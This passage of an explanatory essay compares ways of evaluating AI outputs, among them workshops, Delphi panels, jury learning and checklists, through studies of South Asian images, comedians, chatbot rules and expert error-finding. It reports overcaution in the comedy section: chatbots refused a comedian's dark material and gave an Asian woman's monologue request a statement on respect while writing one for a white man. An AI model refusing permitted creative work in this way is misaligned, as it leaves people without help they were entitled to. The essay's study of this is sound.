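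*Ambiguity* is harder to separate from plurality. Kommers and colleagues define it as the natural conflict between interpretations. A reader can connect a text to their own background in so many ways that no reading is definitive, so even one person may be torn between two readings. Kommers and colleagues complain that evaluators often treat ambiguity as noise, although a poem with only one possible reading would be poorer. A leave message should be unambiguous, because the manager needs to know whether she may call.

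Kommers and colleagues also claim that generative models themselves "do" interpretation, though not as humans do. They compare how a language model relates each word to the whole text with how a reader moves between a line and the whole poem. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, emphasize the reader: "Models make words, but people make meaning." Evaluators don't need to settle this question, because the five-step argument is about what outputs mean to people and would hold even if models understood nothing.

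Kommers and colleagues ask evaluators to make three changes:

- **Test over several exchanges.** They cite research in which people came to see a model's behaviour as social, for example as relationship-building, only after several turns of conversation.
- **Include people.** Evaluators should study what a person and a model produce together, since a user's choices affect the result.
- **Measure the cultural context.** One benchmark they cite compares the norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

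For the leave message, evaluators could let the man reply to the chatbot, see whether he deletes the phone offer, and repeat the test in workplaces with different customs. They could do all of this without talking to one another. One of the article's examples of including people is a benchmark built on more than 10,000 human annotations.

### Which claim supports a workshop?

People who argue for workshops often treat three separate claims as one: that meaning depends on context, that several readings can be valid, and that people must talk to find those readings. Only the third claim is a reason to choose a workshop over a well-designed survey.

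If meaning depends on context, evaluators should choose raters who know the setting and should describe the situation to them. A survey can do both without a group discussion. Thick description doesn't require a group either. Geertz based his account of the sheep on a story he recorded in Morocco in 1968, and wrote the interpretation himself. A single trained scholar can also use the humanities methods that Klein and colleagues describe, such as close reading and archival research.

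If several readings can be valid, evaluators should ask different kinds of people and avoid averaging their differences away. A survey can do this too. Not every judgement is valid, though. The teacher's 4, for instance, was an oversight. Geertz rejected the idea that because complete objectivity is impossible, anything goes. He borrowed the economist Robert Solow's comparison to doing surgery in a sewer because no operating theatre is perfectly sterile.

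Qadri and colleagues offer some evidence that people must talk to one another to judge AI outputs. They argue that researchers who write surveys fix the categories in advance, so raters have to fit their judgements into them. Discussion also filled gaps in participants' knowledge. In Pakistan, for example, participants learned from one another that the holiday of Nauroz differs between regions.

The best evidence is a disagreement about four pictures of Pakistani women in traditional clothes. One participant defended them as representative of the culture. Another replied that all four showed the same culture, and that one could show a woman "from a modern society". This changed the question from whether each picture was accurate to whether the set was varied enough. A survey that asked for a rating of each picture could not have recorded that objection.

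A better survey could include a comment box, ask about sets of pictures, or add a second round in which raters read one another's comments. But its designers would first have to realise that variety within a set mattered. In a conversation, a participant can raise an unexpected point and others can respond immediately, so discussion is most useful when evaluators don't yet know what to ask. Once they do, a survey is better for finding out how many people hold each view, which the 11 participants in Pakistan could not show. This conclusion is an inference, because Qadri and colleagues did not compare their workshops with an improved survey.

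Some knowledge is hard to put into words, even in a workshop. Several participants could explain their objection to an image only by saying it had "a vibe" or "an energy". Qadri and colleagues reasonably conclude that such knowledge may not fit into a rubric. It is also hard to discuss, since the other participants have little to respond to.

### Keeping every rater's label

Evaluators can also preserve a range of views without discussion by storing each rater's label instead of only the majority's. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this for classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Developers usually trained such classifiers on each comment's majority label, so the classifiers learned the views of the largest group.

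Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. The user then chooses a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict. It also shows each juror's predicted vote and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

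In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries. These contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors, as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using the chosen juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The system also predicted the views of the chosen jurors better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05. The 14% figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not whether the new verdicts were better, because the raters disagree about what the right verdicts are.

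More recent projects also preserve differences between raters' judgements. Kommers and colleagues cite a 2026 dataset that groups raters' feedback by demographic, so evaluators can compare how each group judged.

The jurors in *Jury Learning* never deliberate. Gordon and colleagues accept that discussion among raters can resolve some disagreements, but they think many disputes, such as what counts as harassment, probably cannot be resolved. A classifier still has to remove the comment or leave it up, so somebody must decide whose views count. This is a serious objection to relying on workshops, because if the participants still disagree at the end, the developer faces the same choice and has heard from far fewer people than a large dataset includes.

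But a label doesn't include the rater's reason, so the clerk's and the teacher's matching 4s would still look like agreement. A comment box might reveal that the clerk approved of the phone offer, but it wouldn't reveal the teacher's mistake, because she couldn't comment on a sentence she had skipped.

Neither group discussion nor a benchmark gives a neutral sample of opinion. Klein and colleagues argue that no dataset can be truly representative, because whoever selects and labels the data does so from some perspective. They advise researchers to document that perspective, and the same advice applies to organisers who choose workshop participants.

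### When a thin description is enough

Some anthropologists defend thin description. Qadri and colleagues cite Annelise Riles, who wrote about how hard it is to give a thick description of a phenomenon spread across many cultures. An AI company with users in a hundred countries has the same difficulty. It can't hold a workshop about every local custom, but it can run one test everywhere and look for patterns. Qadri and colleagues also cite John Jackson, who regards thin description as a necessary starting point for social research, though "not nearly enough all by itself". For the leave message, for example, there is little point in debating the tone if the chatbot has asked for the wrong number of days.

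Thin scores are also easier to check than interpretations. Geertz admitted that interpretations tend to escape systematic assessment because their supporters often treat them as self-evident. He warned that an interpretation can be coherent and still wrong, since nothing is as coherent as "a swindler's story". He thought interpretive anthropology progresses more by refining its debates than by reaching consensus. A developer who has to choose between two models this week can't leave the debate open as scholars can.

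Some outputs need very little interpretation. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names alphabetically, running the program shows whether it works, whatever the evaluator's background. Engineers could also identify an unfair test in SWE-bench Verified without a workshop, by comparing it with the task description, which never mentioned the function name that the test required. Judging code takes more interpretation when the request is vague, or when the evaluator wants to know whether other programmers will easily understand it.

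## How is an evaluation workshop run?

The organisers of an evaluation workshop choose the participants and the outputs, collect private judgements, lead a discussion, record it, analyse the record and write a report. Qadri and colleagues describe all these stages, so their study of AI-generated images of South Asian cultures is a good example. They worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India and held four workshops of about four hours each.

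### Choosing the participants

Qadri and colleagues recruited through university researchers in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and a research manager in India, all of whom already had local contacts. These partners emailed local institutions, people from their earlier studies and their professional networks. Anyone interested filled in a form about their background, and the organisers selected 15 people in each country. Eleven took part in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and all 15 in India.

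This was a purposive sample, meaning the organisers picked people for the differences they would bring, not at random. The partners advised on which differences mattered locally. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India. Of the 11 participants in Pakistan, four came from Gilgit-Baltistan, a region with roughly 1% of the country's people, and two were transgender. A random sample of 11 Pakistanis would probably have included nobody from either group.

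Recruiting through institutions and personal contacts also skewed the sample. Of the 37 participants, 30 were under 35, and 31 reported an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Older people with less schooling might have had different complaints, for instance about which pictures look out of date.

For the bereavement-leave message, a purposive sample might include people who had recently lost a relative, managers who approve leave, and staff whose jobs keep them on call. Each group would have a different reason to notice the phone offer.

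### Choosing the outputs

Before the workshop, participants wrote their own prompts, each combining a type of person with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers then generated the images and sent each participant a personal collection.

This way, people judged scenes they knew well. But they mostly judged different pictures, so the organisers could not calculate kappa or any other measure of agreement. The prompts were also for particular mosques and festivals, which are probably harder for a model to depict than an ordinary street. The share of bad pictures would therefore be a poor estimate of how often the model fails in everyday use. Organisers who need such an estimate could add a common set of outputs for everyone to judge.

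Some organisers remove certain outputs before the raters see them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a project in which representatives of three disability communities rated AI images of people like themselves. The researchers first took out pictures with deformed bodies to spare the raters, so the ratings don't cover the worst images the models produced.

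### Private judgement, then discussion

Before meeting as a group, participants in Qadri and colleagues' study looked at their own images and wrote comments on whether each was a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined so that participants could work out the meanings together. Private comments record what people thought before anyone influenced them and give quiet participants something to bring to the discussion.

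Organisers with less time can use Think-Pair-Share to fit the same sequence into one meeting. In this exercise, people think alone, talk to a partner and then report to the group. In *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (2026), researchers used such exercises in sessions where 14 people discussed business plans from an AI tool called BizChat. The tool linked each claim in a plan to the entrepreneur's own words, so a neighbour could check whether the plan matched them.

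The South Asian workshops had three parts. Participants first discussed what they wanted from images of their culture, using the pictures they had already judged. They then improved their prompts over several turns with an AI model that handled both text and images. Finally, they compared experiences and evaluated the results. Four hours divided among 11 people gives each about 22 minutes to speak, before subtracting time for the facilitator and the prompting.

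One Sri Lankan participant said that five people looking at the same image would each point out something different, and that after discussing it "we will all have a more keen eye". That is a good reason to hold a discussion, but it also means that people judge the tenth image differently because they discussed the first nine. Organisers who want to compare images should therefore vary the order of the images between groups.

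### From recordings to findings

Qadri and colleagues recorded and transcribed every workshop and translated the transcripts where necessary. They analysed these and the private comments with *reflexive thematic analysis*, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. A researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of text and gradually builds themes from them. *Australian podiatrists' understanding and current practices of reablement for older people*, a study that used the method, lists its six phases:

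1. Read the material until it is familiar.
2. Code it.
3. Generate initial themes from the codes.
4. Review and develop the themes.
5. Refine, define and name them.
6. Write up the analysis.

Researchers can return to an earlier phase whenever a theme doesn't hold up.

A theme in this method is a shared meaning, not just a subject that several people mentioned. One man in Pakistan complained that the pictures had no women in them, and added, "I don't know what they think of us." A researcher might code this as "outsiders see us as backward". The same code would fit his remark that another image looked like Pakistan in the 1970s. Together, these remarks could support a theme like "these pictures show how foreigners imagine us". "Clothing" would be only a topic, because people can make unrelated remarks about clothes. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative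 Medicine* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) gives a real example of a theme, "trapped inside the house", from interviews with parents of seriously ill children.

"Reflexive" means that researchers examine how their own assumptions affect what they see in the material. In other kinds of thematic analysis, several coders apply a fixed list of codes separately and calculate how often they agree. Braun and Clarke reject this for reflexive analysis, where the codes change as the researcher understands the material better. They don't believe there is a correct coding to compare the codes with, and they regard the researcher's subjectivity as a resource.

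Readers therefore need something other than an agreement score to judge the analysis. Braun and Clarke want researchers to state their theoretical assumptions and describe what they did, not just list the standard phases. Qadri and colleagues report that all four of them took part, grouped codes on a digital whiteboard and settled their differences in meetings. They also print many quotations, each with an identifier that readers can look up in a table of the participants' ages, genders, education, regions and languages.

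The main result was a list of five dimensions on which participants judged the images. By Braun and Clarke's standard, these look more like categories than themes, since "missing elements", for example, groups complaints by type rather than by shared meaning. Braun and Clarke found the same mismatch in many of the 20 papers they reviewed, and recommend other methods for researchers who want categories. The dimensions are still useful to someone designing a test, who needs to know what kinds of fault to look for. But another team could reasonably have sorted the same complaints into four or seven kinds.

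### The five dimensions

| Dimension | What participants considered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look as it should? | Sri Lankans could not get an accurate picture of the Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Has the model left out something people would expect? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Do the details belong to this particular culture? | Long dresses and hijabs looked more Arab than Pakistani |
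| Coherence | Do the elements belong together? | A New Year scene had Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns |
| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about people? | Saris suggested an old-fashioned idea of Indian women |

Anyone could check the picture of the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but judging the picture of a press club in Pakistan required a participant who knew the place. That participant explained that women go there to protest, whereas the women in the picture wore jewellery and looked ready for a picnic.

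One Sri Lankan gave an image two out of five because the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. A developer who saw only the score would not know what to fix.

The participants who could only object to a "vibe" gave a developer little more information than a score would. The prompting exercise might help, since a person can sometimes recognise a better picture without being able to say what was wrong with the first one. Qadri and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

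### Should the pictures be flattering?

The participants in Pakistan disagreed about how realistic the images should be. One man asked whether people wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by showing very clean cities without electricity poles. He didn't always want that, because the picture would not be accurate. Another man answered that too much realism would restrict the AI's artistic ability. Qadri and colleagues present this as agreement with the first speaker, but the quote reads more like an objection. A woman said the answer depends on who is asking. Ambassadors and officials want the most flattering images of Pakistan, she said, "but we want to have stray cats" and the poles too.

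The same tension came up when participants argued about four pictures of women in traditional clothes. The woman who defended the pictures had also said that she wouldn't expect to see a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me". She defended a picture that didn't look like her because she was judging what is typical of the place. The man who wanted more variety in the set did not deny that such clothes were typical. Both could be right, and a developer could satisfy both by keeping most of the pictures traditional and varying the rest. They didn't settle how many to vary.

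Qadri and colleagues conclude that discussion helped resolve disagreements about what representation should be, though they say not every dialogue reached consensus. In the exchanges they quote, people make their positions more precise but nobody concedes. These exchanges are better evidence that discussion clarifies disagreements than that it resolves them.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is an older way to collect a group's judgement, and its designers made nearly the opposite choices. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s, mainly for questions on which experts have opinions but no firm evidence. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives it three features, each of which is meant to prevent a common problem with meetings:

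- **Anonymity.** Members answer questionnaires and don't learn who gave which answer, so a dominant person has less influence.
- **Controlled feedback.** After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, which leaves out irrelevant talk. Members can then revise their own answers.
- **A statistical result.** The group's answer is the median or a similar figure from the last round, so nobody has to give in and everybody's opinion counts.

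In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), senior software engineers judged the same pieces of code on a website in three rounds. In each round, they wrote down what the code did, rated how easy it was to understand and ranked the pieces. They then saw anonymous summaries of the group's responses and could change their own. The researchers used the final ranking as the closest available thing to a correct answer.

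Many organisers decide in advance how much agreement counts as consensus. *Developing a medication safety self-assessment tool for high-alert medications in community pharmacies* gives 75% to 85% as the typical threshold, although its own panel used 70%. If 12 people judged the leave message and the threshold was 75%, nine approvals would make the message "helpful", and the other three judges' objections would not affect the verdict. But organisers don't have to aim for agreement; researchers have also used Delphi to bring out dissent, according to the *Protocol for a Delphi consensus exercise to identify a core set* of criteria for choosing health measures.

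Dalkey compared the method with ordinary discussion. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five and answered 20 factual questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. Questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Dalkey accepted that the result was weak on its own, but other experiments also favored questionnaires.

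Dalkey also found, in one experiment, that groups were no more accurate when members wrote down their reasons and read a summary of other people's. For factual estimates, then, the numbers alone may be enough. But when people judge AI outputs, their reasons are valuable even if they change nobody's score, because developers need to know what is wrong with the outputs.

All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. For value judgements, Dalkey could suggest only three signs that a group's answer had some substance: the individual answers are not scattered at random, they move closer together after feedback, and a similar group reaches a similar result. These signs indicate that an answer is reliable, but not that it is valid. Dalkey also mentions some evidence that people hardly converge when they are only saying how they feel about a question. If so, more rounds would probably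 not have settled the argument about stray cats.

Delphi has had critics from early on, including at RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had no scientific validation, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaires. People also disagree about how much time and effort it takes. Dalkey called it rapid, because filling in a questionnaire takes less effort than attending a conference. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, write that it takes months of coordination and specialist time. They have a reason to stress this, since they propose a less demanding version that uses language models, but both claims can be true, because a panel can take little of each member's time and a lot of the organisers'.

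### What each design choice costs

Some teams use adjudication to settle disagreements. For *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, one researcher scored an AI reply against a rubric, then discussed the scores with a second researcher until they resolved every disagreement. As with MoReBench's criteria, users of the benchmark see only the agreed version.

A vote avoids the pressure to agree. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted separately on each criterion for judging medical conversations, and two votes were enough to keep it. They could also write comments, which were used to revise the criteria. But an expert who had noticed a serious problem had no chance to persuade the other two before they voted.

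Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let people discuss a case and still disagree. Online workers first labelled short texts alone. Groups of up to three then discussed the texts they had labelled differently, and each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' final answers until everyone had finished. However, the researchers undermined this design by offering a 50-cent bonus when every member of a group gave the expert's answer, since a lone dissenter could lose it.

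Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which members who had to agree unanimously argued more, changed their minds more often and felt more confident in the verdict. Some of a group's confidence may therefore come from the unanimity rule, so organisers should be careful about treating it as evidence that the group is right.

Participants can be named or anonymous. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* warns that junior people may defer to senior ones, and that a confident speaker can win support for a flawed idea. Anonymity reduces both problems, but it hides facts about participants that can support what they say. A man in Pakistan who complained that everyone in the pictures had a beard could point to a clean-shaven man in the room. When a participant described the egg contests that people hold for Nauroz in Skardu, the others had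 reason to believe him because he came from the region.

Pseudonyms are a compromise that lets participants address one another without revealing who they are. Schaekermann and colleagues gave their workers names such as "Joyful Joliot". Organisers could add a job or a region to each pseudonym, but in a group of 11 that might identify someone. *Defining Elimination of Genital Warts* describes the "group Delphi", or expert workshop, which keeps the rounds and the feedback but gives up anonymity so that the experts can meet and reach consensus sooner.

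The discussion can be live or written. In a live conversation, people can respond immediately to an unexpected point, but the organisers must find a time that suits everyone and pay for transcription and perhaps translation. A written discussion leaves a record without transcription. Schaekermann and colleagues chose text partly because earlier research suggested that a speaker's tone of voice can bias the group.

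Their workers still had to be online at the same time, because the stages began an hour apart and the discussion was live. Each stage took about 15 minutes and paid a dollar, plus two dollars for completing all four, but only 78.2% of the 316 workers finished. The researchers had to exclude 110 of their 418 groups because too few members remained or the one who disagreed had left. Delphi panelists can answer whenever it suits them, but they may wait days or weeks for a response to their argument.

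Participants can be experts or people affected by the outputs. Senior engineers are a sensible choice for judging whether code is easy to read, since they are experts and also have to read it. For many outputs, these are different groups. A technician could check whether an image shows a braille display correctly. The organisation for blind people in Kenya that took part in the disability project also wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, because many Kenyans assume there is little point in educating blind people. But affected people know only their own situation. One participant in Pakistan said that if asked to evaluate images of Africa, he would judge them by his existing biases.

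In the disability project, each organisation's representative first worked with its members to agree on how they wanted to appear, and collected 400 real photographs to show it. The researchers then asked the representative alone to rate 300 AI images on the community's behalf. This takes much less of the members' time than a workshop on every batch of images. But because members argue before the rating starts, the scores don't show any disagreement that remained.

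Workshops can use fixed criteria or make criteria in the session. Fixed criteria let organisers compare models, groups and months, but organisers may choose the wrong ones. A participant from Kashmir explained that a model which adds women in hijabs for the sake of diversity is only showing the majority where she lives. For her, a diverse set would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim. A rubric that counted hijabs as a sign of diversity would have given higher scores to the pictures she found monotonous.

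If participants write the criteria themselves, they can correct mistakes in them, but two groups may use "good" to mean different things, so their scores are not comparable. Organisers can get some of both benefits by letting participants set the criteria in an open first session and keeping those criteria the same in later ones.

Even good criteria can be hard to apply separately. The representatives in the disability project could not consistently distinguish poor representation from poor image quality, so the researchers asked for one overall rating from 1 to 5. That made the task manageable, but a developer can't tell from an overall 2 whether the representation or the image quality lowered the rating.

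### The limits of the South Asian study

Qadri and colleagues did not run a benchmark on the images their participants judged, so their study can't show which complaints an automated test would have missed. A direct comparison would score the same images automatically and count how many complaints of each of the five kinds matched a low score.

The study is also weaker evidence about discussion than it could have been. The researchers say that dialogue can change or reaffirm a judgement but give no figures. They had each participant's private comments, so they could have counted how many people changed their judgement in the workshop and in which direction.

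Because the sample was purposive, the results can't show how common any opinion is, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim they do. They aim for what qualitative researchers call transferability, which leaves readers to judge whether the findings fit another setting. Braun and Clarke would agree that a small sample isn't a flaw in this kind of research, but a developer choosing a default for millions of users still needs to know how common each opinion is.

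The paper doesn't name the image model, so it is hard to tell which of the complaints would apply to newer models. The study also covers only images, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how to run such a workshop for text.

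## What have workshops found about chatbots and writing tools?

In most workshops on text, people try a chatbot or rate its replies alone, then meet to discuss them. A finding from the solitary part is not evidence for discussion, even if the researchers call the whole event a workshop.

### Is a chatbot useful to comedians?

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the rest joined three smaller groups online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing alone with ChatGPT or, in some online sessions, Google's Bard. They then filled in questionnaires and joined a one-hour focus group, a discussion in which moderators asked prepared questions.

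One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, which rates a tool from 0 to 100 on six qualities, such as enjoyment and whether the results were worth the effort. A score of 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The comedians' scores averaged 54.6, with an average of 50 in the Edinburgh group and 60 in the online groups, which met later and could use newer models. Mirowski and colleagues found no significant difference, but with ten people in Edinburgh and ten online, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

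The focus groups explained the low score. Comedians liked the chatbots for quick first drafts and scene structure, but they usually had to write the jokes themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Many also blamed the safety filters. A comedian who wrote dark material said the chatbot had stopped helping because it seemed to have flagged a risk of suicide.

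Another comedian, working on a monologue about Asian women, got a statement about respect and inclusion. A colleague remarked that the chatbot was uncomfortable with an Asian woman's monologue but had just written one for a white man. The wording suggests that the colleague tried the second request after hearing about the first. If so, the conversation produced a small experiment in which only the identity in the request changed. A benchmark could measure how common the problem is by sending a model hundreds of such pairs and counting the refusals.

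Either of two newer humour tests could check the complaint about blandness by showing whether one model's jokes are duller than another's. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had an automated system compare jokes from nine models in pairs, then used the wins and losses to rank the models. Specialised models did as well as far larger ones. In *HumorGen* (2026), people judged 60 pairs of anonymous jokes, each pair about the same headline, and voted for the funnier joke without any discussion.

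Neither would show whether a chatbot helps a comedian write. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (Romanowski, Valois and Fukui, 2025) introduces a third test, which is even less relevant because it measures how well models pick out the funny lines in transcripts of stand-up comedy. The leading models scored at most 51% and people scored 41%, but a comedian needs to write new punchlines, which this test doesn't measure. Researchers could test usefulness by having comedians write some sets with a chatbot and some without, then comparing how audiences respond. Mirowski and colleagues didn't do this, so their evidence of usefulness is the comedians' own opinion.

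That opinion is also hard to separate from the researchers' expectations. Before the study, Mirowski and colleagues had predicted complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness, and they asked the focus groups about them. They acknowledge that the questions could have influenced the answers. The comedians could have disagreed, and they did praise some uses, but the study is weak evidence that comedians would have raised these four subjects unprompted.

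Some participants went further and said AI would never write comedy as well as people do, because it has no life experience. A focus group can show why comedians believe this, but not whether it will be true of future models.

### Which rules do people want chatbots to follow?

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, used discussion to find out what counts as an appropriate reply. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. Each group came from one of four communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

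To get replies that people could reasonably disagree about, the researchers had a language model generate conversations in which a user tries to provoke a chatbot. They then chose ambiguous conversations and left out the most toxic. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot says the user would probably be eligible. When the user mentions working as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

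Working alone, participants first rated each reply on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and gave their reasons. They then discussed the replies in a 90-minute session and rated each one again, without seeing one another's ratings. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge the user's case and should have suggested somewhere that could.

Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. Under one rule, a chatbot should not assume anything about users' identity, preferences or intentions unless they have stated it. The phone offer in the bereavement-leave message would break this rule, because the man never said he was willing to take calls.

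The study reports what people said in a group. The main article gives no figures for how ratings changed between the two rounds, so readers can't tell from it how much discussion changed people's judgements.

Bergman and colleagues instead compared the communities' rules with three sets that AI developers had written, for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. These are the largest differences, as shares of each set:

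| Kind of rule | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |

These results don't show that the communities care less about harm than developers do. The researchers had left out the most toxic replies, so participants had little reason to ask for rules against threats or abuse. The conversations were also about the treatment of particular communities, so weapons and privacy were unlikely to come up. The percentages depend on how the researchers combined similar comments. For example, the rule about assumptions began as three rules from three communities.

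The better evidence is that people in all four communities wanted impartial replies, but two of the three developers had no rule that the researchers classed as impartiality. A benchmark could test whether a chatbot follows such a rule only after someone had thought to write it.

Bergman and colleagues say their process was not fully deliberative, because the groups didn't have to reach a consensus. That seems more like a strength, since requiring consensus could have hidden disagreements. A more serious limitation is that participants didn't use the chatbot or propose the rules themselves. The researchers also leave open whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules. A developer could test this by training one model on each set of rules and having members of the same communities judge the replies.

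Other projects have since collected rules by voting. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process that gives every participant an equal chance to express views and vote. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a representative sample of the American public submitted more than 1,000 statements about how a chatbot should behave in a sensitive area such as mental health. Not everybody voted on every statement, so the researchers predicted the missing votes and combined them with the real ones.

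Like surveys, such votes can show how widely people support a rule, though predicted votes may be wrong. Researchers could find out what discussion contributes by giving the same replies to focus groups and to voters, then comparing the rules each method produced.

### Errors that experts miss

Experts can overlook errors in an AI system's answers even when they know the right answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this with scientists who asked an AI system about their own papers. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, an older and fairly small model, so the number of errors is little guide to how current systems perform, but the kinds of error are more likely to remain relevant.

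Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. The scientists and a model developer then labelled the faults separately. Of their 49 labels, 20 overlapped, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The developer saw that an answer about tests of a microphone array was missing details, while one of the scientists knew that it omitted the main early test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array.

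The whole team met for three two-hour sessions to group the labels. These discussions mainly organised errors that people had already found alone. After a second phase with other scientists, the list had 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented information, incomplete answers and misunderstood questions.

In that second phase, ten scientists judged answers about their own papers in individual two-hour sessions. They first pointed out whatever they noticed, then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the first version of the list. Only one scientist found invented citation details, such as false authors or dates, before seeing the checklist. Eight found them with it, according to the paper's table, although the text names only five.

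Even five would be a large improvement, and it came without any discussion. The teacher who skipped over the phone offer might likewise have noticed it if a form had included the question "Does the message promise anything the user didn't request?" Part of the improvement could have come from reading the answers a second time, because the checklist always came last. A group that reread the answers without a checklist would have separated the two effects. The scientists also found the checklist tiring.

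Like a survey, a checklist covers only what its designers have thought of. But the ten scientists, each working alone and before seeing the checklist, also found three kinds of invented information that its first version omitted, including false equations. An open-ended session with one expert can therefore reveal something the organisers didn't expect, just as a group conversation can.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could catch some of these errors, for example by looking up citations in a digital library. They think other errors, such as missing a paper's main point, are hard to catch automatically. When one scientist asked how a kind of lens-like device is made, the system described what the device does. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it didn't answer the question.

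A benchmark could catch that error if the scientist wrote down in advance what a good answer must include, as the experts did for MoReBench. This is feasible but demanding, because it takes an expert's time for every question. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't build an automated version, so their division between the two kinds of error is a reasonable but untested prediction.

### Experts who rewrite the criteria

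Experts can also use discussion to improve the criteria that a model judge will apply. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team that tried this while building a chatbot to advise teachers. One of the paper's researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, watched its daily work and interviewed the developers and teaching experts.

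The developers had drafted criteria from online advice about good teaching, but realised the criteria were too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the criteria in a shared document, looked at chatbot replies alongside the model judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

The experts disagreed with some of the scores and made the criteria more descriptive. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether a new wording changed its scores, so they made only minor edits. They also had trouble remembering that they were evaluating the criteria, while the judge evaluated the chatbot. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and another wanted to change them and see the new scores immediately. Both requests would be fairly easy to meet.

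The team scored replies outside the workshops. Experts started the scoring in interviews, where they had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over, believing they now understood how the experts would judge. The developers also adjusted the model judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

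One developer guessed that expert input would improve the evaluation from six out of ten to nine. The team could have measured any improvement by asking experts to score a sample of replies, then checking whether the judge agreed with them more often under the new criteria than under the old ones. Without such a comparison, the workshops show that experts can make criteria more detailed, but not that the detail improved the judge's scoring.

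The developers also chose criteria in a questionable way. If most replies got a perfect score on a criterion, the developers considered replacing it with one that separated the models better. This is sensible for ranking two models, but a criterion can be essential even if both models pass it. For example, the experts stressed that teachers sometimes tell them about problems that could damage the teachers' careers. A chatbot should keep such information confidential even if every competing chatbot does too.

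In individual interviews, some experts worried about how the project would use their knowledge. One had given the team "all my tips and tricks" and joked about the chatbot taking the job. A benchmark of the chatbot's replies would miss this concern because it isn't about the replies, but individual interviews were enough to reveal it. The study covers one team at one university, so other teams may have different problems.

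### What does a group add to a series of interviews?

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) used focus groups rather than interviews because participants might prompt one another to say more, but it didn't test that assumption. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) used both methods, with 31 people in eight focus groups and 12 in individual interviews.

Participants had to decide whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chance of finding work. They could read up to 36 short explanations of the system, and they answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker. They voted privately at the start and the end, and each group also made a joint decision. They judged a scoring system, not a chatbot's text, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference.

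Interviewees, who worked alone, answered more questions correctly than group members, with an average of 3.2 out of four against 2.2 (calculated from the individual scores in the paper). However, 11 of the 12 interviewees had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Among university-educated participants, the averages were 3.2 for interviewees and 2.9 for group members. Interviewees also had 20 minutes for the questions, while groups had 15 because they needed time for their joint decision. The study is therefore weak evidence that groups understand less. It does show that groups can skip difficult work, since every group settled for an estimate of the job-seeker's score, while several interviewees calculated it exactly.

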